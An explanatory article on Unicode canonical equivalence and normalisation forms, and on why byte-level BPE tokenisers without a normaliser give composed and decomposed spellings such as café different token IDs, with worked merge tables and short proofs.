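# How byte-pair tokenisers treat canonically equivalent Unicode strings, and what this does to model behaviour

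## Characters, code points, bytes and tokens

The Unicode standard assigns numbers to the characters of the world's writing systems, and it allows more than one spelling for many accented letters. For example, a program can store the last letter of café as one number, U+00E9, or as two numbers, U+0065 for a plain e followed by U+0301 for an acute accent that attaches to it. Both versions look the same on the screen, and Unicode defines them as the same text (its term is *canonically equivalent*), but their bytes differ. In UTF-8, the usual way of turning Unicode text into bytes, the first version of café is 63 61 66 C3 A9 and the second is 63 61 66 65 CC 81.

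Most software compares text by comparing these stored values. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (Gorman and Pinter, 2024) gives the examples of the C function strcmp and Python's == operator, which both treat the two forms of é as unequal even though they look identical. Apple's programming language Swift is an exception. Its == operator treats the two forms as equal, but the isEqual() method of Apple's NSString class does not, according to *Unicode, normalization and APFS* (2021), an article on The Eclectic Light Company, a website about Mac software.

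Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also start from the stored values. A tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces called tokens, often by a method called byte-pair encoding (BPE), and replaces each token with a number. The model works only on those numbers. The two spellings of café can therefore reach a model as different inputs, and the model may respond to them differently.

### From visible characters to bytes

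A *code point* is a number in Unicode's range, which the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* gives as 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal. It is usually written as U+ followed by the hexadecimal digits. A *combining mark* is a code point, such as the accent U+0301, that attaches to the character before it. The letter é can be *precomposed*, as the single code point U+00E9, or *decomposed*, as e followed by the accent (U+0065 U+0301). Unicode contains precomposed letters largely because older character sets did, and text in those sets had to be converted to Unicode and back without loss.

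A *grapheme* is what a reader would call one character. The Unicode Consortium publishes rules for finding the boundaries of these "user-perceived characters". Café has four graphemes in either spelling, but four code points in one and five in the other.

Programs that count code points can give misleading results for canonically equivalent strings. *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026) discusses this problem for software that transcribes handwriting or speech. Such software is usually scored by its character error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that separate the output from the correct text, divided by the correct text's length in characters. If the correct text has a composed café and the software outputs a decomposed one, a count by code points finds one replacement (e for é) and one insertion (the accent). The error rate is then 2/4, or 50 per cent,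 although the transcription has no visible mistake. Moe and Roald advise researchers to count graphemes instead, and to state how they converted the text before comparing it.

UTF-8 turns each code point into one to four bytes, a byte being a number from 0 to 255. Code points below U+0080 take one byte with the same value, so c, a, f and plain e become 63, 61, 66 and 65 in hexadecimal. Code points from U+0080 to U+07FF take two bytes. The encoder writes the number as eleven binary digits, then puts 110 before the first five and 10 before the last six. U+00E9 is 00011 101001, which becomes 11000011 10101001, or C3 A9. U+0301 is 01100 000001, which becomes 11001100 10000001, or CC 81. The composed spelling of café ends in C3 A9 and the decomposed one in 65 CC 81, so the two share no bytes after the first three.

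| | Composed café | Decomposed café |
|---|---|---|
| Graphemes | 4 | 4 |
| Code points | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 63 61 66 C3 A9 | 63 61 66 65 CC 81 |
| The same bytes in decimal | 99 97 102 195 169 | 99 97 102 101 204 129 |

### From bytes to token IDs

A *token* is a piece of text that the tokeniser handles as a unit. It may be a whole word, part of a word or a single byte. The *vocabulary* is the fixed list of tokens that a tokeniser can produce, and a *token ID* is a token's number in that list. For tokenisers that work on bytes, *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) formally defines the vocabulary as a finite set of non-empty byte strings, and tokenisation as a function that maps any byte string to a sequence of members of that set. The function's input contains no record of how the text looks. The simplest tokeniser of this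 kind would have 256 tokens, one for each byte value, and could use the value itself as the ID. It would then turn the two spellings of café into the two lists of decimal numbers in the last row of the table.

Real tokenisers have longer tokens and more stages. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, a documentation page for a widely used open-source library, lists four stages that text passes through in a fixed order.

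The *normaliser* comes first and rewrites the text. It is optional, as Hugging Face's *Components* notes. Some normalisers convert text to one of Unicode's standard forms, such as NFC, which uses composed letters wherever Unicode allows it, or NFD, which decomposes them all. An NFC normaliser turns both spellings of café into the five bytes of the composed one, and an NFD normaliser turns both into the six bytes of the decomposed one. Other normalisers also remove capitals and accents. Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* shows that the tokeniser of one version of BERT, an early language model from Google, changes "Héllò hôw are ü?" to "hello how are u?". The same normaliser turns both spellings of café into plain cafe. A tokeniser without a normaliser leaves both spellings unchanged.

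Next, the *pre-tokeniser* cuts the text into chunks, and no token can cross a cut. Different tokenisers cut text in different places. Given "Hello, how are you?", OpenAI's GPT-2 pre-tokeniser separates the comma from "Hello", while Google's T5 pre-tokeniser cuts only at spaces and leaves the comma attached.

The third stage turns each chunk into tokens. BPE does this with *merges*, learned rules that each join two adjacent units into a longer one. The tokeniser then looks up each token's ID. Hugging Face calls this stage the "model", which is separate from the language model that later takes the IDs as input. Finally, a post-processor adds any special tokens the language model needs, such as one that marks the start of a text.

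A tokeniser that applies no Unicode normalisation may have two tokens for the same letter in its vocabulary. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokeniser affects language models, gives the example of é, which can have one token made from the single code point and another made from e and a combining accent. The two tokens look the same when printed.

The language model receives only the IDs, not the rendered shape that makes the two spellings look identical to a human reader. It first uses each ID as a row number in a large table and fetches that row, a list of numbers called an *embedding*, whose values were set during training. The ID carries no information about spelling or shape, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 need not resemble each other. Two é tokens have separate rows, and if their embeddings are similar, that is because the tokens occurred in similar contexts in the training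 text.

This is not true of all models. Gorman and Pinter mention systems that render text as an image and process that, which may help with invisible differences of this sort, provided no earlier step has altered the text. They do not expect the same of models that read single bytes or characters instead of using a learned vocabulary. Those models still receive different sequences for the two spellings, though they may handle the inconsistency better than models with longer tokens.

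### Where decomposed text comes from

Decomposed text is less common than composed text. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* FAQ describes text outside NFC as rare and says that much of the text on the internet is already in NFC. If training data follow the same pattern, a model is trained on the composed é far more often than the decomposed one. But several ordinary tools produce decomposed text, usually without notifying the user.

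File names on Apple computers are a familiar example. Apple's older file system, HFS+, converted every name to a variant of NFD, so a folder named with a composed Café was stored under the decomposed form. Its successor, APFS, stores names as it receives them. Apple then had to add conversion elsewhere in macOS, because early users of APFS, especially Korean speakers, had trouble with names in two forms. The Eclectic Light Company describes a 2021 test in which the Finder, the Mac's file manager, refuses to give a folder the decomposed name when a folder beside it already has the composed one, because it treats the names as identical. According to the Unicode Consortium, the Finder still decomposes file names, so a name copied from a list of files may well be decomposed.

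PDF files are another source. The format records how a page should look, and software that extracts the text has to work out which characters the page contains. Programs do this differently. The Eclectic Light Company's *28 years after Unicode, we still can’t handle accents* (2019) describes a user who tried to copy a web address out of a PDF. The address worked when copied from Adobe Acrobat, which produced composed letters, but failed when copied from Apple's Preview, whose underlying software produced decomposed ones, because browsers do not convert between the two. In WordPress' *Normalize characters with combining marks to precomposed characters*, a ticket in the blogging software's bug tracker, a user reports the same problem with German. The letters ä, ö and ü, copied from a PDF on a Mac, arrived as plain vowels followed by U+0308, a combining diaeresis, and searching and proofreading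 then failed on the words that contained them. One tester on the ticket found that Adobe Reader decomposed ü but left the other umlauts composed, so a single copied passage could contain both kinds.

In scientific papers, the cause may be the PDF itself. LaTeX, a typesetting system, can draw a letter and its accent as two separate characters, one over the other. *Combine base characters and diacritical marks* (Crain, 2015), a patch for the PDF library Poppler, detects such overlaps and outputs a base letter followed by a combining mark.

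Some keyboards also produce combining marks directly. According to Microsoft's *Two Phonetic Scripts* (2022), the default Vietnamese keyboard in Windows 11 does this for tone marks, while Telex and VNI, two alternatives that users can install, insert fully composed letters. Text typed on the default keyboard often mixes precomposed letters with combining marks. The letter ế has a circumflex and an acute accent, and *What's the difference between Tiếng Việt, Tiếng Việt, and Tiếng Việt?* (2012), a blog post about Windows, lists three ways to store it: U+1EBF, U+0065 U+0302 U+0301, and U+00EA U+0301, which is a precomposed ê with a separate tone mark. The third is neither NFC nor NFD. The post attributes it to the Windows keyboard, whose design follows an older Vietnamese encoding, code page 1258. Docs.rs' *windows 1258*, the documentation of a conversion library, warns that text decoded from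 that encoding is not necessarily in NFC, unlike text from the other single-byte encodings that the library handles.

Tłįchǫ, an Indigenous language of northern Canada, has the same problem as Vietnamese. According to a message from Cunningham on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, typing the language's name on its Windows keyboard produces NFD. A user can also enter several marks on one letter in an order that matches no standard form.

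Some languages cannot be written entirely in precomposed characters. Yorùbá, which over 40 million people speak, writes certain vowels with a dot below and a tone mark above, and Unicode has no single code point for ọ́ or ẹ̀. *Yorùbá in Unicode* (Túbòsún, 2026) explains that even text in NFC has to store ọ́ as U+1ECD, the o with a dot, followed by the combining accent U+0301. Combining marks therefore do not show that a text is in the wrong form. Writers can also begin with the accented ó and add the dot, which gives a different sequence for the same letter. Túbòsún reports that Twitter counted tone marks against its 140-character limit, and that citation indexes list the same scholar's name in several forms without recognising them as one person.

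The same mixture appears in the data used to train and test language software. Gorman and Pinter found the Hindi word for "flood" encoded in two ways in the Hindi Dependency Treebank, a published collection of annotated sentences. One encoding has a precomposed letter, U+095D, and the other has the plain letter U+0922 followed by a combining dot, U+093C. They also found an Arabic word whose marks are ordered differently in two published corpora.

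### Different tokens and different behaviour

All of these cases concern two ways of storing the same text. They are easy to confuse with *look-alike characters*, which resemble each other but are not canonically equivalent. The Cyrillic а (U+0430) and the Latin a (U+0061) are identical in many typefaces, but they are different letters, and no Unicode normal form converts one into the other. Túbòsún found similar substitutions in titles in the British Library's catalogue, where cataloguers who could not type the Yorùbá dot below had used an ogonek, the small hook in Polish ą. A reader who searches for the correct spelling will not find those books, and normalising the catalogue would not help. Most published experiments on language models have varied look-alikes, so their results are at best indirect evidence about the two spellings of café.

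Whether two canonically equivalent spellings produce different tokens depends only on the tokeniser. Anyone with a copy of it can determine this exactly by encoding both strings and comparing the lists of IDs. Different tokens may also change the model's behaviour. For example, the model might answer a question correctly in one spelling and wrongly in the other, or refuse a request that it would otherwise grant. Whether this happens depends on what the model has learned, and only experiments can show it.

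Different tokens can produce the same behaviour. "Colour" and "color" have different tokens, but a model that has read plenty of both will probably give the same answer whichever of them a question contains. It is harder to guess whether this is also true of a decomposed é, which the model has read much less often. If two spellings yield the same token IDs, the model has received the same input twice, so any difference between its answers must have another cause, such as randomness in text generation or a separate filter that examined the prompt before the tokeniser did.

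## What Unicode counts as the same text

Whether two strings count as the same text in Unicode depends only on their code points, not on how they look. The *Conformance* chapter of the Unicode Standard defines two strings as canonically equivalent if their full canonical decompositions are identical. To find a string's full canonical decomposition, a program replaces each precomposed character with its parts, repeats this until nothing breaks down further, and then puts the combining marks in a fixed order. Both spellings of café are equivalent because they decompose to U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301.

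The test checks whether two results are identical, so if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Every string therefore belongs to exactly one group of equivalent strings. Each group has one string in NFD and one in NFC, and for plain English text these are the same string.

The rules for canonical equivalence are the same in every language. A Swedish dictionary lists ö as a separate letter after z, and a German one sorts it with oe, but in both, ö is canonically equivalent to o followed by a combining diaeresis, not to o alone or to oe. If software makers add equivalences of their own, they cannot describe the output as NFC or NFD.

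### Decomposing, sorting and recomposing

The procedure is easiest to follow with a letter that has two marks, such as the ệ in Việt. This letter has five equivalent spellings:

| Spelling of ệ | Code points | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| ệ (the NFC form) | U+1EC7 | E1 BB 87 |
| ẹ, circumflex | U+1EB9 U+0302 | E1 BA B9 CC 82 |
| ê, dot below | U+00EA U+0323 | C3 AA CC A3 |
| e, dot below, circumflex (the NFD form) | U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | 65 CC A3 CC 82 |
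| e, circumflex, dot below | U+0065 U+0302 U+0323 | 65 CC 82 CC A3 |

The program first decomposes the string, using mappings from the Unicode Character Database, a set of tables that accompanies the standard. U+1EC7 maps to ẹ and a circumflex, and ẹ maps to e and a dot below. Whistler (2025) calls this step recursive in *Unicode Normalization Forms*, an annex to the standard, because a character's parts may have their own mappings.

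The program then sorts the marks by *combining class*, a number from 0 to 254 that every code point has. Letters, digits and most other characters have class 0. Ordinary marks above a letter, such as the circumflex, have class 230, and ordinary marks below it, such as the dot, have class 220. The program swaps two adjacent marks whenever the first has a higher class than the second, until no such pair remains. Characters of class 0 never move, so a mark cannot end up on a different letter. Of the five spellings of ệ, only the two with the circumflex before the dot need a swap, and all five are then U+0065 U+0323 U+0302.

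The Unicode Consortium originally chose combining classes so that marks that would occupy the same space would share a class. A circumflex and a dot below have different classes because they do not touch, and the letter looks the same whichever was entered first. A circumflex and an acute accent both go above the letter, where their order can determine which is closer to it. Both have class 230, so normalisation never swaps them. The letter ế is therefore equivalent to e, circumflex, acute, but not to e, acute, circumflex.

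The sorted string is the NFD form. To produce NFC, the program goes through it from left to right and tries to join each character to the last class-0 character before it. It replaces the two with a precomposed character if Unicode has a suitable one and nothing between them blocks the join. A character between them blocks the join if its class is 0 or at least as high as the later character's. In ệ, the e joins with the dot to make ẹ, which then joins with the circumflex to make ệ.

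The two characters need not be adjacent. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a z is followed by four marks: a stroke through it, a cedilla, a diaeresis below and an acute accent. Only the acute accent composes with z, giving ź. The other three marks have lower combining classes than the acute accent, so they do not block it from composing with the z. The NFC form is ź followed by those three marks.

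NFC can also replace one precomposed letter with another. Unicode has no single code point for a d with dots both above and below. If a writer enters ḋ and adds a dot below, NFC decomposes the text into d, dot above and dot below. It then puts the dot below first and recomposes the sequence as ḍ followed by a dot above. The text looks the same, but both of its code points have changed.

Each ệ in a text can independently have any of its five spellings, so a text with n of them has 5ⁿ equivalent versions from that letter alone. That gives 25 versions for two letters and 9,765,625 for ten. An experiment that compares the NFC and NFD versions of a prompt tests only two of these and leaves out all the mixed ones, including the kind that the Windows Vietnamese keyboard can produce.

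### Korean syllables

Korean writing groups its letters, called *jamo*, into square blocks of two or three. Unicode has code points for the jamo and also for each of the 11,172 possible modern syllables. The syllables follow a regular order, so a program can work out their decompositions by arithmetic instead of looking them up. The code point of a syllable is

AC00 (hexadecimal) + (L × 21 + V) × 28 + T

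where L is the position of the first consonant in a list of 19 that starts at U+1100, V is the position of the vowel in a list of 21 that starts at U+1161, and both positions count from 0. T is the position of the final consonant in a list of 27 that starts at U+11A8. It counts from 1, and a syllable without a final consonant has a T of 0.

The syllable 한 (*han*) consists of U+1112, U+1161 and U+11AB. Their positions are L = 18, V = 0 and T = 4. AC00 is 44,032 in decimal, so the code point is 44,032 + (18 × 21 + 0) × 28 + 4 = 54,620, or U+D55C. To decompose the syllable, a program subtracts 44,032, which leaves 10,588, and divides by 588 (21 × 28). This gives L = 18 with a remainder of 4. Dividing that remainder by 28 gives V = 0, and the new remainder is T = 4.

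한 has a third spelling, the precomposed syllable 하 (U+D558) followed by the final consonant U+11AB. This spelling is in neither NFC nor NFD. In UTF-8, the NFC spelling takes three bytes, this one takes six, and the NFD spelling takes nine.

French and German have accents on a minority of letters, so most of a text is the same in NFC and NFD, but in Korean every syllable changes. Each syllable takes two or three times as many bytes in NFD as in NFC, which may be why Korean speakers were among the first to notice when Apple's file system stopped converting file names.

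### Characters that Unicode encoded twice

Some characters, which Whistler calls singletons, decompose to a single other character. The Kelvin sign, U+212A, maps to the ordinary letter K, U+004B, and the ohm sign, U+2126, maps to the Greek capital omega, U+03A9. The ångström sign, U+212B, maps to the letter Å, U+00C5, which decomposes further into A and a combining ring. Unicode includes these singletons, like many precomposed letters, because older character sets had them.

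Every normal form replaces singletons. When NFC recomposes A and the ring, it always produces the letter Å, not the ångström sign. Converting normalised text between NFC and NFD loses no further information, but neither conversion can restore a Kelvin sign that the first normalisation replaced.

The Greek question mark, U+037E, looks like a semicolon and canonically maps to the semicolon, U+003B. Unicode therefore counts the two characters as the same text, even though they punctuate sentences differently. After normalisation, readers and programs can tell only from context that a semicolon in a Greek text marks a question.

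Whistler notes that normalisation never changes text made up entirely of ASCII characters, the 128 code points from U+0000 to U+007F that cover basic English. But an ASCII string can be equivalent to one that is not ASCII. The word "OK" can also be spelled with a Kelvin sign, which replaces the single byte 4B with E2 84 AA. Few people would type this by accident, but someone could use it to vary a prompt without changing its appearance.

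Canonically equivalent strings of Chinese characters can look different. Unicode contains *CJK compatibility ideographs* (CJK stands for Chinese, Japanese and Korean), which it took from older standards that gave separate codes to slightly different shapes. Despite their name, they have canonical mappings to the ordinary characters, as the Unicode Consortium explains. For example, U+FA19 is a traditional form of 神 (U+795E), the character for "god". Japanese fonts commonly draw the left side of U+FA19 as 示 and that of U+795E as 礻, and some people use the older shape in their names. NFC and NFD both replace U+FA19 with U+795E, which removes the difference in shape. Writers who need to preserve such a shape can now use a *variation sequence*, the ordinary character followed by an invisible code point that selects a form.

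### The order of marks in Arabic and Hebrew

Equivalent Arabic strings can have their combining marks in different orders. In a fully marked spelling of Muhammad, the second m has both a shadda (U+0651), which marks a doubled consonant, and a fatha (U+064E), which marks a short a. Writers usually put the shadda first. But the shadda has combining class 33 and the fatha 30, so NFC and NFD both put the fatha first. Text in the usual order is therefore in neither form, although it contains nothing to compose or decompose.

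The Unicode Consortium guarantees only that equivalent strings will have their marks in the same order after normalisation, and does not claim that this order is linguistically correct. Software that displays text should draw both orders alike, and may rearrange the marks internally to do so, for instance by moving the shadda back in front of the vowels.

Hebrew vowel points each have their own class, so reordering them produces an equivalent string. In some Biblical texts, however, their order affects how the text looks. To prevent normalisation from swapping two marks, a writer can insert the combining grapheme joiner (U+034F), an invisible character of class 0, between them. The string with the joiner is not equivalent to the string without it.

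The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that some Hebrew and Arabic marks have different classes even though they occupy the same space around a letter. It can do little to correct this, because it has promised that text in a normal form will stay in that form in later versions of Unicode, and changing a mark's class could break that promise.

### Letters that NFC leaves decomposed

NFC does not always choose the precomposed letter. Hindi writes certain sounds by adding a dot, the *nukta*, to an existing consonant. Eight of these letters have precomposed code points, U+0958 to U+095F. The Unicode Consortium's *Devanagari* (2025), the code chart for Hindi's script, notes that all eight are on the standard's list of *composition exclusions*, characters that NFC takes apart and does not put back together. One of them is ढ़, the letter that Gorman and Pinter found in two encodings in a Hindi treebank.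 NFC and NFD both convert its precomposed form, U+095D, to U+0922 U+093C, which lengthens it from three bytes to six.

Three other letters in the chart, U+0929, U+0931 and U+0934, also decompose into a consonant and a nukta, but NFC keeps them composed because they are not among the eight. The script and the mark do not determine which letters NFC will compose, so a developer has to consult the list or use a library that does.

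Martin (2025), answering a question about U+0958 on the Unicode mailing list, explains that the designers of NFC mainly wanted it to match existing text, and did not choose composed letters to save memory. Experts advised them that, for Devanagari, matching existing text meant using the decomposed forms. Another participant suggests that this was because ISCII, the earlier Indian standard, also stored the nukta separately.

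Some characters are on the list because Unicode added them late. Whistler gives the hypothetical example of a new code point for Q with a caron (the mark in č). Existing NFC text would already contain Q followed by a combining caron. If NFC began to compose the pair, that text would no longer be in NFC. The Consortium therefore fixed the composition rules at version 3.1 of its character database, in 2001. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2026), for Unicode 18.0, retains that version. Under the same rule, a new code point for the Yorùbá letter ọ́ would not change how NFC stores it.

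### Similar strings that are not equivalent

Unicode also defines a looser relation, *compatibility equivalence*, for characters that represent the same underlying text but may differ in appearance or behaviour. A full-width letter and its ordinary form are compatibility equivalent, as are the Roman numeral Ⅳ (U+2163) and the letters IV. NFC and NFD keep such pairs distinct, while NFKC and its decomposed counterpart, NFKD, merge them. All canonically equivalent strings are also compatibility equivalent, so NFKC also merges everything that NFC does.

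A few characters have a different result in each of the four forms. One is ẛ (U+1E9B), an old-fashioned long s with a dot above:

| | Composed | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | NFC: ẛ (U+1E9B) | NFD: long s, dot above (U+017F U+0307) |
| Compatibility | NFKC: ṡ (U+1E61) | NFKD: s, dot above (U+0073 U+0307) |

NFKC can change a text's meaning by removing formatting such as superscripts, which turns 2⁵ into 25. Whistler warns against applying the compatibility forms blindly, and compares them to converting text to capitals, which is useful for some kinds of matching but not always appropriate. Converting the text to NFC or NFD afterwards cannot restore what the compatibility forms removed. Whether such losses matter for a language model depends on the task.

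The distinction between canonical and compatibility equivalence is partly historical. The ohm sign is canonically equivalent to a Greek omega, but the micro sign µ (U+00B5) is only compatibility equivalent to the Greek letter μ (U+03BC), though the two look just as similar. NFC therefore replaces the ohm sign in "5 Ω" with an omega but keeps the micro sign in "5 µm".

Characters can look alike without being equivalent. The Latin K, the Greek capital kappa (U+039A), the Cyrillic К (U+041A) and the Kelvin sign can all look identical, but only the Kelvin sign is canonically equivalent to the Latin letter.

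Invisible characters also produce strings that look alike but are not equivalent. A zero-width space (U+200B) in the middle of a word has no visible effect in most programs, but all four normal forms keep it because it has no decomposition. Inserting such characters into a prompt therefore changes the text by Unicode's definition, while decomposing its accents does not.

Indian scripts also have sequences that look the same but are not canonically equivalent. The Devanagari vowel आ (U+0906) looks like the letter अ (U+0905) followed by the vowel sign ा (U+093E), but unlike é, it has no decomposition. The Unicode Consortium lists the two-part version among sequences that writers should not use, with similar entries for 16 other Devanagari vowels. Normalisation will not correct a text that contains the wrong version.

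Canonically equivalent strings may look different from each other in some programs. Lindenberg Software's *Issues in Devanagari cluster validation* describes how text-display software often checks whether a sequence of Devanagari characters is valid and inserts a dotted circle if a character is not allowed there. The specifications and the programs differ on which sequences are valid, so a sequence may look normal in one program and show a dotted circle in another.

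| Two strings | Do they usually look alike? | Same after NFC? | Same after NFKC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| é and e with a combining acute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kelvin sign and K | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arabic shadda and fatha in either order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| U+FA19 and 神 (U+795E) | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Micro sign and Greek μ | Yes | No | Yes |
| ⁵ and 5 | No | No | Yes |
| Latin K and Cyrillic К | Yes | No | No |
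| A word with and without a zero-width space | Yes | No | No |
| आ and अ with the sign ा | Depends on the program | No | No |

Looking the same and being canonically equivalent overlap, but neither implies the other. Researchers who choose test strings by eye will tend to mix the two. They can check whether two strings are canonically equivalent by converting both to NFC and comparing the results.

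### Joining two normalised strings

Joining two strings that are each in NFC can produce a string that is not. For example, "Viê", which ends in U+00EA, is in NFC because it contains nothing to compose. A combining dot below followed by "t" is also in NFC, because the mark has no letter before it. The joined string contains ê followed by a dot below, which in NFC is the single code point U+1EC7.

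In the other normal forms too, joining two normalised strings can produce an unnormalised one. In one of Whistler's examples, the first string is an a with a combining circumflex and the second is a combining dot below. Both are in NFD, but the joined string has its marks in the wrong order. In Korean, joining 하 to the final consonant U+11AB gives an unnormalised spelling of 한. That consonant has combining class 0, so a program cannot rule out the problem by checking that the second string does not begin with an accent or similar mark.

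Any substring of a normalised string is also normalised, but joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not, for example when the second begins with a combining mark. Normalising the few characters around the boundary fixes this. Few people begin a text with a bare combining mark, but it can happen, so software that builds a prompt from a template and a user's message should normalise the finished prompt, even if both parts were already in NFC.

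### What the standard requires of software

Under clause C6 of the Unicode Standard, a program must not assume that two canonically equivalent strings have different interpretations. According to the comments on the clause, this means that no program ever has to treat equivalent strings differently, and no program may rely on another to do so. The comments add that software would ideally always interpret equivalent strings identically, but that there can be practical reasons to distinguish them, for example in a display mode that shows users how their text is stored.

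In its FAQ, the Unicode Consortium is stricter and advises programmers to always compare equivalent strings as equal, which the C and Python comparisons do not do.

Under clause C7, a program that purports to leave the interpretation of a text unchanged may replace parts of the text with canonically equivalent strings but may not otherwise alter its characters. A web form can therefore convert a message to NFC and still conform, but converting it to NFKC or deleting an invisible character counts as a change to the text.

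A tokeniser that gives equivalent strings different tokens does not break these clauses. C6 limits what a program may assume about the meaning of two strings, and a tokeniser can produce two lists of token IDs without making any such assumption. The standard also allows low-level software to work directly on stored values without interpreting them as characters, which fairly describes a byte-level tokeniser.

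The system as a whole is harder to defend. A language model interprets text in the ordinary sense of the word, so if it answers a question correctly in one spelling and wrongly in the other, the system has interpreted equivalent strings differently. C6 does not forbid this outright, but this behaviour falls short of the ideal in the comments and resembles none of the exceptions they describe, which are deliberate choices or fallbacks for limited software. In its implementation guidelines, the Unicode Consortium tells developers to consider the spirit of the conformance rules as well as their letter. By that standard, an unintended difference in answers is a defect, even if the tokeniser conforms.

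A developer would break C6 by relying on the difference between composed and decomposed spellings. For example, a filter might block a word in its composed spelling but allow the decomposed one because it treats them as different words. A developer might also hide a signal in a text by switching between the two spellings of é and expect other software to preserve it. C7 allows any program that handles the text on the way to convert it to NFC, which would erase the signal.

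The same freedom complicates experiments on language models. A researcher may send a decomposed prompt through a web interface that composes it before tokenisation. The model then gets the same input for the composed and decomposed prompts, so comparing its answers doesn't show how it handles decomposed text. To be sure which spelling the model received, the researcher has to check the string as it enters the tokeniser.

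## Why byte-pair encoding separates equivalent strings

Byte-pair encoding uses only a string's bytes and a list of merges learned from the byte pairs in its training text. Unless a normaliser applies Unicode's equivalence rules, byte-pair encoding always gives canonically equivalent strings different tokens. How much the tokens differ depends on the number of bytes, the tokeniser's training text and the pre-tokeniser.

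### Learning and applying merges

Developers train a BPE tokeniser on a collection of text before they train the language model. In byte-level BPE, the vocabulary starts with only the 256 byte values. The pre-tokeniser cuts the text into chunks, and the training program counts every pair of adjacent units in each chunk. It joins the most frequent pair into a new unit wherever the pair occurs, adds that unit to the vocabulary and counts again. This continues until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, as Altıntaş and Raffel (2026) explain in *MoTo*.

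The result is an ordered list of merges, and a merge's position in the list is its *rank*. To encode new text, the tokeniser cuts it into chunks and splits each chunk into bytes. It then joins the adjacent pair with the lowest rank, and repeats this until no remaining pair is on the list. The docs.rs source code for *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a reimplementation of OpenAI's tokeniser library, also merges lower ranks first.

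Because the program learns merges in a fixed order, a small vocabulary is the beginning of a larger one trained on the same text. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokeniser with 262,144 tokens that its developers cut down to several smaller sizes. In a small trial, a cut tokeniser was identical to one trained at the smaller size. A merge for a rare pair, such as e and a combining accent, comes late in the list, so a large vocabulary may include it when a small one does not.

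### Both spellings of café, step by step

Suppose that a training text consists of café five times, thé four times, cafe without an accent three times and car twice, and that every é is composed. Each word is one chunk. The pair c and a occurs ten times, more often than any other, so it becomes the first merge. The first four merges are:

| Rank | Pair | Count | New token | ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
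| 1 | c + a | 10 | ca | 256 |
| 2 | C3 + A9 | 9 | é | 257 |
| 3 | ca + f | 8 | caf | 258 |
| 4 | caf + é | 5 | café | 259 |

The numbers are invented, and the IDs continue from the 256 byte values, which have the IDs 0 to 255. With these four merges, the tokeniser encodes the two spellings of café as follows:

| Merge | Composed café | Decomposed café |
|---|---|---|
| Start | c, a, f, C3, A9 | c, a, f, e, CC, 81 |
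| 1 | ca, f, C3, A9 | ca, f, e, CC, 81 |
| 2 | ca, f, é | (does not apply) |
| 3 | caf, é | caf, e, CC, 81 |
| 4 | café | (does not apply) |
| Token IDs | 259 | 258, 101, 204, 129 |

The composed spelling of café becomes one token and the decomposed spelling becomes four, with no IDs in common. If the training text had also contained many decomposed words, the program could have learned to join the bytes CC and 81, then e and the accent, and finally the whole word. The decomposed café would then also be a single token, but with a different ID.

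Readers can follow the same steps in GPT-4's tokeniser using OpenAI's tiktoken library. The library includes a teaching version of the encoder that can show how the tokeniser handles a text, according to *tiktoken 0.14.0*, CERN's copy of the documentation.

### Why different strings never share a token sequence

Let T(x) be the list of token IDs that a tokeniser produces from a string x, and let D be the decoder, which turns IDs back into text. The tokeniser is *lossless* if decoding always restores the exact input, i.e. D(T(x)) = x for every x. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of a tokeniser.

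Two different strings can never have the same token sequence, because the tokeniser is lossless. Suppose two strings x and y have the same tokens, so T(x) = T(y). Decoding the same tokens gives the same text, so D(T(x)) = D(T(y)). Lossless tokenisation means that D(T(x)) = x and D(T(y)) = y, so x = y.

The proof applies to the two spellings of café just as it does to "café" and "tea", because it does not depend on what the strings mean or how they look.

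Byte-level BPE without a normaliser is lossless because merges group bytes without changing them. A program decodes a list of tokens by writing out their bytes in order.

Several token sequences can decode to the same string. In the example, the tokens "caf" and "é" decode to the composed café, as does the single token "café". The 2026 paper calls such alternative segmentations "non-canonical", but the term is unrelated to canonical equivalence because the string stays the same. Some developers make a tokeniser choose a segmentation at random, but the composed and decomposed spellings still cannot share a token sequence, because each sequence decodes to only one string.

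### What changes with a normaliser

Suppose the tokeniser first converts its input to NFC. Let N be this conversion and E the remaining stages, which are lossless. Then T(x) = E(N(x)).

If x and y are canonically equivalent, they have the same NFC form, so the later stages receive the same input and produce the same tokens.

Conversely, if x and y have the same tokens, the earlier proof, applied to E, shows that N(x) = N(y). According to Unicode's annex on normalisation, converting a text to NFC gives a canonically equivalent text. So x and y are both canonically equivalent to the same string, and therefore to each other.

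Two strings therefore have the same token sequence after an exact NFC step exactly when they are canonically equivalent. The same argument also works for NFD. It works for NFKC too, but with compatibility equivalence as the condition, so ⁵ and 5 would have the same token.

A tokeniser with a normaliser is not lossless as a whole. If a user enters café in decomposed form, a tokeniser that applies NFC decodes the tokens to the composed form.

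### When the assumptions fail

Both proofs require every stage after the normaliser, if there is one, to be lossless. This condition can fail if the vocabulary lacks some bytes or characters. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) lists three things a tokeniser can do with input it cannot represent: stop with an error, drop the input or replace it with something else. Dropping or replacing the input can give different strings the same tokens.

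*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that several tokenisers, particularly ones trained only on English, had no token for 32 of the 128 byte values tested, including the left brace and most control characters. A tokeniser that dropped the left brace would give "{x}" and "x}" the same tokens.

Some tokenisers replace each unknown word with the same special token, so the language model receives the same input for any two unknown words. Gorman and Pinter found that the tokeniser of multilingual BERT, which does not use BPE, did this to three words in a sample of Arabic without vowel marks.

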